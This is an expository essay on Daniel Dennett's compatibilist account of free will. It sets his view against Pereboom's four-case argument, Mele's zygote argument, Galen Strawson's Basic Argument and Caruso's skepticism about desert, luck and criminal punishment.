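Dennett often illustrated a lack of freedom with a story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyzes a cricket as food for her young and brings it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look around, then comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. According to Wooldridge, this once happened forty times in a row.

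The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behavior that looks thoughtful but is a fixed routine. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the word to describe a common fear about free will, that we may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found it misleading. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the original experiment in 1879. One of his wasps did repeat her inspection forty times, but wasps of the same species from another colony soon learned to drag the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a different species around 1900. After they moved her prey four times, their wasp also took it in without another inspection.

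Jane Brockmann's 1985 study was much more systematic. She tested 31 wasps and put each one's prey in up to 15 unusual positions. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also be useful. Some wasps go into the burrow to turn around so they can pull the prey in after them, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey helps stop it from getting stuck. Digger wasps can be flexible in other ways. Wasps of one species look after several nests at once. After a single inspection they remember what each larva needs and adjust how many caterpillars they bring that day and the next.

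Dennett was still using "sphexish" for the rigid behavior of insects in 2003, long after this evidence had appeared. But his account of freedom doesn't depend on the wasp, because the bridge-playing doll also illustrates the contrast it needs, between an agent that can respond to a change that matters and one that can't. Real digger wasps, which sometimes break out of the routine, fit his view that autonomy comes in degrees better than the wasp in the story does.

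### Caused but not controlled

Dennett thought that the woman's past can cause her to use these abilities as she does without controlling her. A controller wants something to behave in a certain way, keeps track of what it does, and corrects it when it goes wrong. The past has no aims for the woman, and it can't find out what she is doing now and adjust its influence. In his debate with Caruso, Dennett called the idea that the past could do this "nonsense."

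Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrated the difference between causing and controlling something with ballistic trajectories and remote control. Someone who fires a cannonball causes it to land where it does but can't correct its course once it has left the barrel. Someone who flies a drone by radio can see it drifting left and steer it back.

Dennett also used the example of a spacecraft too far away to steer from Earth. A radio signal can take more than ten minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If engineers on Earth saw a lander heading for a boulder, it would crash long before their correction arrived. So they have to build it to detect obstacles and change course without them. The engineers caused it to have these abilities, and its computer may be completely deterministic, but during the landing the spacecraft controls itself. Dennett suggested that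 we think of ourselves as drones with the controls on board.

The distinction also matters in ordinary life. Suppose a recruiter wants the woman to take the job abroad and sends her false reports that her father is in excellent health. Whenever she hesitates, he sends another. He has an aim for her and uses her reactions to overcome her resistance, so he has some control over her. If her father really is in excellent health, that fact may influence her just as much, but it won't do anything to stop her from changing her mind.

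Harris wrote that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agreed, but added that people who love their strings will protect them from anyone else who wants to pull them. To do this, they need to keep some of their thinking private. He thought autonomous people have a responsibility to guard against manipulation, so we can sometimes blame them for letting themselves be duped.

The philosopher John Lemos objected that causes beyond a person's control still made her the kind of agent she is. Dennett accepted this but replied that no controller can control everything, including all of its own controls. If control required that, nothing would control anything. This seems right about control, but it leaves open whether people have enough control to be responsible.

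### The Moral Agents Club

The Mars lander controls itself, but nobody would blame it for a bad landing. Dennett thought we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she meets six conditions, and he called those who meet them the Moral Agents Club. A member is well informed, has roughly well-ordered desires, responds to reasons, and is not under another agent's control. She could have done otherwise, in the broad sense that Taylor and Dennett defended, and she is punishable, meaning she has something to lose. All six conditions come in degrees.

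A machine could in principle be a free agent, since none of the conditions depends on what an agent is made of. But Dennett thought robots would not normally be punishable. If engineers can restore a robot's mind from a backup and keep replacing its parts, it has little to fear from us. The same would be true of Superman if there were no kryptonite. To make a robot punishable, its creators would have to give it a mind that nobody could back up and a body that nobody could keep repairing indefinitely.

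In *What Can We Do?*, a 2019 essay on artificial intelligence, Dennett argued that we rely on people's promises partly because they have something to lose by breaking them, and that a machine with nothing to lose could not give us that assurance. This is a good reason to be careful about trusting such a machine. It is less clear that a moral agent has to be vulnerable, because a being that nobody could harm might still care about keeping its word.

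### Professor Plum's four cases

Most compatibilists agree with Dennett that someone under another agent's control is not fully responsible. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument uses this against them. He first published it in 1995, and the best-known version is in his book *Living Without Free Will*. In all four cases, earlier causes determine that a man called Professor Plum will kill Ms. White for personal gain.

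1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly, using something like radio. They make him reason selfishly, and he therefore decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly. They don't interfere again, but because of the programming he decides to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist, and because of this training he decides to kill White.
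4. Plum grew up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. The distant past and the laws of nature determine that he will reason selfishly and kill White.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. He doesn't act on an irresistible desire, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have held back given certain other reasons, such as a high risk of getting caught. He often reasons selfishly, but not always.

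Many people think Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between any case and the next could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and if our world is deterministic, we are all in the same position. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in every case.

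McKenna distinguished hard-line replies, which deny that we should excuse Plum even in the first case, from soft-line replies, which point to an important difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* takes the hard line and advises against a soft-line reply to Pereboom. Pereboom can often answer soft-line replies by changing the story to remove whatever difference his critics have found.

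Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, answers that the hard-line reply fails to deal with many plausible interpretations of the argument. The details of the first case matter. In the best-known version, the neuroscientists produce Plum's mental states from moment to moment, so his earlier thoughts may have no effect on his later ones, and it is doubtful that he is reasoning at all. Pereboom later changed the story so that they press a button once, just before Plum starts to think. Plum then does his own reasoning, but he resembles a man who is more selfish than usual after a bad night's sleep, and we don't usually excuse such a man for murder.

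### Dennett's reply to Pereboom

Dennett refused to look for an exact point at which Plum becomes responsible, again comparing responsibility to mammals, which had no exact beginning either. This is a good answer if Pereboom is asking for a sharp boundary. But biologists can say what changed as mammals evolved, such as how the animals fed their young, so Dennett also needed to say what changes between the first case and the fourth. His list of conditions answers this, because other agents have less and less control over Plum. They interfere with his thinking in the first case, program him once in the second, and train him as a child in the third. In the fourth, nobody has any special plan for him.

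Pereboom suggests removing this difference too, by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. Plum would reason in just the same way, and many people would still excuse him, although no other agent controls him. Kane made a similar objection, which Harrison quotes with approval in *Free will and luck* (2005). Someone paralyzed by illness is no freer to dance than someone being held down. Kane could not see why it should matter more whether nature or another person determined someone's character.

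But a controller often differs in practice from a mere cause. If the wind blows a door shut and locks you in, you can still climb out of the window. A jailer might notice you climbing out and lock the window too. So a controller who keeps watching you can take away options that a mere cause leaves open. This supports Dennett's distinction, but only for controllers who keep watching. It doesn't explain why we should excuse Plum in the second case, since the neuroscientists program him and then leave him alone.

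Pereboom accepts that Plum has a general ability to refrain from killing, but he asks whether Plum could have used it on this occasion. Dennett again rejected the question if it means whether Plum could have refrained with every atom in the same state. He thought we should instead ask whether something impaired or overwhelmed Plum's self-control that day. In the fourth case, Plum's self-control may well have been intact.

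### The zygote argument

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, is about a planner who intervenes only once. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out what would follow from anything she might do. She assembles a zygote, the single cell from which a person develops, inside a woman. It grows into Ernie, a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie considers his options carefully and does what he judges best, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

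The argument then has three steps:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. In a deterministic world, no difference between Ernie's origin and that of an ordinary person matters for freedom or responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or is morally responsible.

Mele doesn't take a side on whether compatibilism is true, but he thinks the argument is a serious challenge to it.

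By Dennett's standard, Diana does not control Ernie. She has an aim for him, but she never checks on him or corrects him, and the result would be the same if she died the day after making the zygote. The engineers also designed their spacecraft for a purpose, and Dennett said that it controls itself once they can no longer steer it. To be consistent, he seemingly should reject the first step and say that Ernie is free.

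An incompatibilist can reply that Diana doesn't need feedback because she already knows everything that will happen. The engineers had to give the spacecraft the ability to avoid obstacles because they didn't know which ones it would meet, whereas Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do and made him so that he would do it. If this is not control, then perhaps people who fear determinism fear something other than control in Dennett's sense.

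Harrison offers a similar case about engineers who can build a human foetus that will grow up to do exactly what they want. They can also predict what a natural foetus will grow up to do, and to save money they leave it alone if it already suits them. They built Larry, while David is a natural foetus whom they inspected and left alone. The two men grow up with identical characters. Many compatibilists would say that David is responsible and Larry isn't, but David fits the engineers' plan just as well as Larry does. Harrison concludes that Larry is excused because something determined his will, not because he is part of someone else's plan.

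The example makes it hard to excuse Larry just because he is part of a plan, but it doesn't show that determinism rules out responsibility. If the engineers can tell from a foetus everything that David will ever do, then earlier causes determined his will as well. A compatibilist could just as reasonably conclude that both men are responsible. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt took this view, holding that even if a manipulator gives somebody a new character, that person is responsible for the choices it leads to.

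Dennett had already argued with Mele about whether a person's history matters for her autonomy, for example if brainwashers have secretly given her new values. In *Natural Freedom*, Dennett complained that Mele's thought experiments depend on "mere logical or conceptual possibility." The same complaint applies to Diana, because nobody could predict thirty years of a person's life from a single cell. This is a reason to be wary of our first reaction to the story, since we may picture Diana watching over Ernie and ready to step in, although she does neither in the story. But the complaint doesn't refute the argument. Mele is asking what determinism implies, and an imaginary deterministic world can help answer that, as Dennett's own use of the Game of Life shows.

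*Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) suggests a better reply. It accepts that Ernie is less free than ordinary people in one respect, because he is more subject to another person's will. But it denies that people must be independent of others' wills to be morally responsible. If this is right, we may correctly sense that something is wrong with Ernie's situation but wrongly conclude that he is not responsible. The paper also points out that the argument causes trouble for some libertarians. Suppose Diana's world were slightly indeterministic, so that she could make it only 99% likely that Ernie would do what she wanted. Many people would probably still be uneasy about him, which suggests that Diana's plan bothers them at least as much as determinism does.

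Pereboom and Dennett agree that Plum, in the fourth case, can consider reasons, foresee consequences, learn from criticism and keep a promise. Pereboom thinks these abilities are not enough for basic desert. Dennett thought that no agent in any world, deterministic or not, could meet the requirements for basic desert, so he saw no reason to make it the test of whether Plum is free. Pereboom also thinks that chance would not give us basic desert, so they don't disagree much about determinism. They disagree mainly about whether Plum's abilities are enough for him to deserve blame in some other sense, and whether that sense can serve the purposes for which people use the word "deserve."

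## Can determined agents deserve praise and blame?

Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021) introduces the debate between Dennett and Caruso with the case of an accountant who steals hundreds of thousands of dollars from his employer. When caught, he asks for leniency because he grew up in poverty, but it turns out he has done this before. The accountant can foresee consequences, consider reasons and keep a promise, so by Dennett's standard he is probably a free agent. Caruso agrees that these abilities matter, but denies that they could ever make someone deserve to suffer.

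### The Basic Argument

The best-known argument for Caruso's conclusion doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, called it the Basic Argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. You do what you do because of the way you are.
2. So you can be truly responsible for your actions only if you are also truly responsible for being that way, at least in some important mental respects.
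3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have intentionally made yourself that way.
4. To do that, you must already have had a character with its own values and preferences, which guided your choice.
5. To be truly responsible for that choice, you must also have been truly responsible for that earlier character, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

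Suppose an accountant steals because he is greedy, and he is greedy partly because he decided at twenty to put money first. He made that decision because of what he already cared about. If we keep going back, we reach a child whose genes and surroundings made him what he was. Galen Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he points out that how they try to change, and how well they succeed, depend on what they are already like.

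Chance doesn't make the accountant responsible for his choice, because he is no more responsible for a random event in his brain than for his genes. *Determinism and Luck*, an essay against compatibilism, replies that desires and character can explain a choice without determining it. That may be true, but it doesn't solve Kane's problem of explaining how the person controls which way an undetermined choice goes. Strawson also considers a self that stands apart from the person's character and makes the final decision. This self would decide as it does because of the way *it* is, so his argument would apply to it too. Neither Dennett nor his critics can therefore answer Strawson by settling whether such an inner decider exists.

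Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible that some people justly suffer forever in hell while others enjoy heaven. He thinks many atheists believe in this kind of responsibility too. In his example, you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake when you see someone collecting for charity outside the shop. What you do seems entirely up to you, and it would still seem so if you believed in determinism. Strawson reports that the argument convinced almost all of his students, and that only two, both religious, rejected it in fifteen years.

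### Growing into responsibility

Dennett would reject the second step. When Caruso said that what makes us who we are ultimately comes from factors beyond our control, Dennett answered, "So what?" In his book with Caruso, Dennett argues that people grow into autonomy. An infant controls almost nothing. As she matures, she can control more of what she does, and later some of her attitudes and habits, without ever having to create herself.

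People can acquire new abilities by using ones they already have. Nobody is born speaking French, for example, but a child can learn it using abilities that don't include knowledge of French. Self-control could develop in a similar way.

But some properties can't be acquired gradually by something that started without them. Suppose we call a fortune clean only if every dollar in it came from clean money. If the fortune began with a theft, no amount of careful investment would make it clean. Strawson's true responsibility is similar, because it depends on where a person's character came from, all the way back. Dennett's gradual account explains how the accountant became able to control himself, but it can't show that he is responsible in Strawson's sense.

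Dennett thought that we look for a lack of self-control when we excuse people, and that bears and babies lack it too, which is why we don't try to reason with them. Strawson says that compatibilists have often admitted that nobody has true responsibility, but he replies that true responsibility is what most people mean by moral responsibility.

Strawson concludes that it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for the natural color of their hair. This follows if "just" means ultimately just in his sense. But the threat of a penalty gives an accountant a reason not to steal, and he can act on it, while nobody can grow different hair to avoid a fine. Dennett thought this kind of difference was enough to support a useful notion of desert.

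### Promises and penalties

Dennett tried to explain desert without appealing to anything ultimate. Suppose you make him a promise, he changes his plans because of it, and he then finds out that you broke it without an excuse. He thinks you deserve some bad consequence, even if it is only his anger. He blames you for what you did, but he thought people have good reason to keep the practice of blaming because we all need to be able to count on one another.

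He compared this with sport. A soccer player who commits a serious foul deserves a red card. The referee gives it because of the foul, without working out whether it will do any good. But soccer has red cards in the first place because the game would not survive without such penalties. Dennett challenged skeptics to say whether they would abolish penalties in sport on the grounds that players lack real free will. If they wouldn't, he asked why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to "the much more important game of life."

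Pereboom's foreword to the book makes a similar point about courts. If a legal system exists because it keeps people safe, and its judges consider only what the defendant did, it would make sense for them to say that the accountant deserves his sentence.

Caruso replied that Dennett had justified blame and punishment by their benefits. A skeptic can accept that justification, because he denies only *basic* desert. Caruso and Dennett both reject retributivism, the view that a wrongdoer should suffer because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not his suffering helps anyone. Caruso doubted that talk of "just deserts" makes much sense without retributivism, and called Dennett's position "quasi-retributive." Dennett answered that if what the promise-breaker deserves isn't basic desert, "so much the worse for basic desert."

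An example that goes back to Immanuel Kant helps separate the two ideas. A man murders everyone else on a remote island. He can't escape or reform, and nobody will ever visit. Punishing him would protect no one, deter no one and uphold no practice, because the society is gone. If you still feel that he deserves to suffer, you seem to believe in basic desert. Dennett could say that this feeling comes from habits of judgment that are useful in our own society. That may explain the feeling, but it doesn't justify making the man suffer.

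The comparison with sport also has a weakness, which is that soccer players choose to play and can stop. Dennett thought that autonomous people tacitly accept being held to account as a condition of their political freedom. But the accountant never chose to join a society with laws against embezzlement, and he could hardly have left all such societies. Dennett can reply that almost anyone able to choose would rather have the rights of a competent adult, and the penalties that come with them, than live under permanent supervision. This is plausible for most people, but less so for someone who began life with few of the advantages those rights are supposed to bring.

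### How much of this is about words?

In a review of Dennett and Caruso's book, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes the two as "disagreeing to agree." Dennett accepts that nobody has the ultimate control that Caruso says we lack, and Caruso accepts almost all of Dennett's practical distinctions between people who can control themselves and people who can't.

Caruso doesn't want to ignore wrongdoing either. In *Short take on a book* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne notes that Caruso still thinks people are "answerably responsible." Caruso's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), explains what this involves. We can ask the accountant why he stole the money and whether he thinks it was right. If his answer is bad, we can demand an apology and ask him to change. Pereboom justifies this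 by three future benefits: protecting people, repairing relationships and improving the wrongdoer's character.

Both Dennett and Caruso could say "But you promised!" to someone who broke a promise. They disagree about whether we may then say that this person deserves to be worse off. Coyne, who sides with Caruso, complains in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that it is hard to see why Dennett opposed retributive punishment if he believed in just deserts. Dennett answers that someone can deserve a penalty under a useful rule without it being good in itself that they suffer. The distinction is real, but a person who hears that an offender "deserves" prison may well miss it.

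### What do most people believe?

If most people already use "free will" and "desert" as Dennett did, Caruso is denying something they never believed in, but if they use the terms as Caruso does, Dennett was changing the subject. Researchers have tried to find out how most people use them, with mixed results.

In an experiment published in 2007, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described two universes to participants. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. More than 90% of participants thought Universe B was more like ours. The researchers then asked one group whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what he does, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who falls in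 love with his secretary and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children. In this group, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that strong emotions about Bill's crime distorted people's judgment. But a concrete story may also help people think about what a determined agent would be like. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that many people who deny responsibility in such experiments think that in a deterministic universe a person's beliefs and desires have no effect on what he does. This confuses determinism with something like fatalism. In 2020, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found evidence of the opposite mistake. Many people who say that a determined person is free seem to imagine that he could still have done something other than what the causes required.

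Results from other countries are mixed. Coyne cites a four-country survey in which most people thought that nobody could be morally responsible in a deterministic universe. But in 2019, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues published a larger survey of 5,268 people in 20 countries. Participants tended to hold wrongdoers responsible even when the wrongdoers could not have done otherwise or were not the ultimate source of their actions. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see a conflict between free will and determinism.

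Many people probably have no single, settled concept of free will. These studies are also limited evidence about desert, because someone who calls Bill "fully morally responsible" could have either Dennett's kind or Caruso's in mind.

### Does luck even out?

Caruso also argues that luck makes desert unfair. Dennett gave his best-known answer in *Elbow Room*, with a footrace in which runners start a yard further back for each month after January that they were born. Those born in December therefore start eleven yards behind those born in January. Nobody chooses when to be born, so this would be unfair in a 100-yard dash. But Dennett thought it wouldn't matter in a marathon, because runners would have so many other lucky and unlucky breaks along the way. A good enough runner would have plenty of chances to catch up. He wrote that in life too, "luck averages out in the long run."

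This is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each runner has 10,000 breaks during the marathon, and that each break is equally likely to put him a yard ahead or a yard behind. The breaks will mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net gain or loss of around 100 yards, which is much more than the head start. But a marathon is about 46,000 yards, so a runner who is 1% faster gains about 460 yards. In a race this long, the faster runner will usually win.

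But the calculation assumes that each break is independent of the ones before, and early luck often affects later luck. A child who reads well at six may get harder books and more encouragement, and so be further ahead at ten. If an advantage grows by 5% a year, it is about seven times as large after 40 years.

Canadian youth hockey, for example, traditionally grouped children by calendar year, so a boy born in January could be almost a year older than a teammate born in December. In the 1980s, the psychologist Roger Barnsley and colleagues found that far more players in the top junior leagues were born early in the year than late. Coaches probably picked the bigger, more mature boys for the better teams, where they got more practice and stronger opponents. So a small head start that had nothing to do with talent seems to have grown over the years.

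The footrace also doesn't explain why one runner is faster. If he inherited strong lungs or had a devoted coach, that was luck too. The philosopher Neil Levy uses this point in an argument he calls the Luck Pincer, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relies on two kinds of luck. Constitutive luck affects what a person is like, such as how greedy or patient he is. Present luck affects him around the time he acts, such as his mood or which considerations occur to him. Levy argues that every morally significant act involves at least one of these, and that each rules out moral responsibility.

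A compatibilist might reply that the accountant could have worked to become more honest. But whether he tried and succeeded would have depended on the character he already had or on some chance event, such as meeting an honest friend. Levy concludes that we can't undo the effects of luck with more luck.

Dennett agrees that luck doesn't undo luck, and says that undoing it takes "work and skill." He and Caruso argue about this in an excerpt from their book. Dennett points out that people know about luck and can plan for it by wearing glasses, taking medicine, avoiding temptation and staying off icy roads.

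Caruso answers that whether someone can recognize his own flaws and do something about them is also a matter of luck. Dennett replies that a person who lacks the character for hard work may be lucky enough to have a persistent coach who helps him develop it, but this only moves the luck from his character to the coach. Caruso also says that he could easily have been born in a country at war and, at thirteen, had to join one of two armed groups or see his family massacred. He thinks that most people, including Dennett, would then be capable of murder. Dennett replies that, if we are going to imagine such things, Caruso could also have been born a starfish or a cucumber. This misses the point, because Caruso needs only the plausible claim that ordinary people would often do terrible things in terrible circumstances. Dennett admits that he might have become a murderer "through no fault of my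 own."

Dennett's better reply is that a skill that began with luck is still a skill. A surgeon may owe her abilities to good schools and steady hands, but patients still have good reason to prefer her to an incompetent one. We likewise have good reason to trust people who can control themselves, and to expect more of them. But this doesn't show that the surgeon deserves a better life than someone who never had her chances.

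Ordinary morality sometimes lets luck affect how we judge people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Kant thought that a good will which achieved nothing because of bad luck would still shine like a jewel. But as Dennett noted, if two drivers speed and only one hits a bump and kills somebody, the law may punish that driver more severely, even though the other was only luckier. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense is similarly divided about whether people must have created themselves to be truly responsible, and that this makes the Basic Argument unpersuasive. This division weakens Strawson's appeal to what everyone believes, although people may simply be mistaken to let luck affect blame.

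### Punishment or quarantine?

Caruso cares about luck largely because of what it implies for criminal justice. He complains that courts look only at the time of the crime, asking whether the accused was competent and knew what he was doing. He wants to look at the person's whole history, including poverty, violence, poor housing and bad schools, and to act on these causes before they lead to crime. Dennett also wanted to make much greater allowances for bad luck, and to reform prisons without abolishing them. Someone who accepts Dennett's kind of desert can still work to improve schools, so the two need not disagree about prevention.

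They disagree more about what to do after a crime. Pereboom and Caruso note that we sometimes quarantine people with dangerous diseases, even though their illness isn't their fault. We do this because people have a right to protect themselves and others. They argue that the same right allows us to confine a dangerous criminal even if he doesn't deserve it. Caruso calls his version the public health–quarantine model.

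The model limits what we may do to criminals. We don't quarantine someone for a cold, and similarly, monitoring may be the most we can justify for some minor crimes. We should try to rehabilitate people we confine, just as we try to cure people in quarantine. Even if someone can never safely be released, we must not make his life worse than safety requires.

It might be enough to keep the accountant away from other people's money. Dennett would probably object that this gives the next accountant too little reason to be honest. Any confinement may also deter people, but Boudry explains that Caruso treats deterrence as a welcome side effect, not a justification.

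Dennett tested the model by imagining a pill that removes all criminal tendencies and has no side effects. Caruso accepted that we would have no reason to confine a murderer for even a day after he took it. Dennett thought the laws of such a society would neither win nor deserve respect. Here their disagreement is clearly about more than words. Dennett thought a past crime could justify a penalty even when the criminal was no longer dangerous, because the rules need enforcing, while Caruso thought only the danger could justify confinement.

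Boudry raises a further problem for Caruso. Walter, a peaceful man, kills his wife's lover in a jealous rage and immediately regrets it. Donald is a sadistic psychopath who hasn't killed anyone yet but is waiting for his chance. If only danger matters, we have more reason to lock up Donald than Walter. Caruso says we may not confine innocent people, since they aren't dangerous, but Donald is innocent and dangerous. Caruso could reply that in practice nobody can reliably identify people like Donald. This is a good reason for caution, but it would disappear if our predictions became good enough. Dennett's account explains more easily why Donald should stay free, since he hasn't broken any rule.

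Because Dennett's account justifies punishment by its good effects, it might seem to make it right to frame an innocent person when this would prevent many crimes. Dennett can reply that nobody would agree to live under a practice that allowed this, and that framing innocent people would destroy the trust the practice is meant to protect. Caruso and Pereboom avoid the problem by appealing to the right of self-defense instead of the best overall consequences.

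### Living without desert

Dennett feared that widespread skepticism would do great harm. He once wrote that if nobody is really responsible, we should empty the prisons, and no contract is valid. This doesn't follow from Caruso's view. Caruso gives other reasons for confining dangerous people, and a skeptic can also have good practical reasons to enforce contracts.

Some experiments seemed to support Dennett's fear. In a widely cited 2008 study, people cheated more on a problem-solving task after the researchers weakened their belief in free will. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several attempts to repeat this result failed. It also describes a 2014 study in which people with weaker belief in free will were less eager for retribution but supported punishment just as much when it had useful effects. We can't tell from these studies what would happen if a whole society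 gave up the belief for generations.

Personal relationships may be a harder test than the law. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, argued in 1962 that attitudes such as resentment and gratitude are central to our relationships. Pereboom thinks we could replace resentment with disappointment, sorrow and a determination to prevent further harm. Boudry doubts that people could do this. He imagines Dennett cheating Caruso out of his share of the royalties from their book, reasoning that a man who doesn't believe in moral responsibility can't blame him for it. Boudry bets Caruso would be as angry as anyone else. Boudry may be right, but people can feel anger and still decide that it doesn't justify hurting someone.

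Caruso's 2026 book, *How to Live Well Without Free Will*, argues that we can have love, friendship and good choices without it. In *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, Carroll (2026) said that he and Caruso disagreed about some terminology but not very much about the substance. Carroll also thought that Caruso wanted to reject free will because of the consequences of believing in it, especially the idea that people might deserve punishment. Those consequences alone would be a poor reason to think that free will doesn't exist, because a harmful belief can still be true. But they could be a good reason to stop using the term, if people who hear that the accountant acted of his own free will tend to conclude that he ought to suffer.
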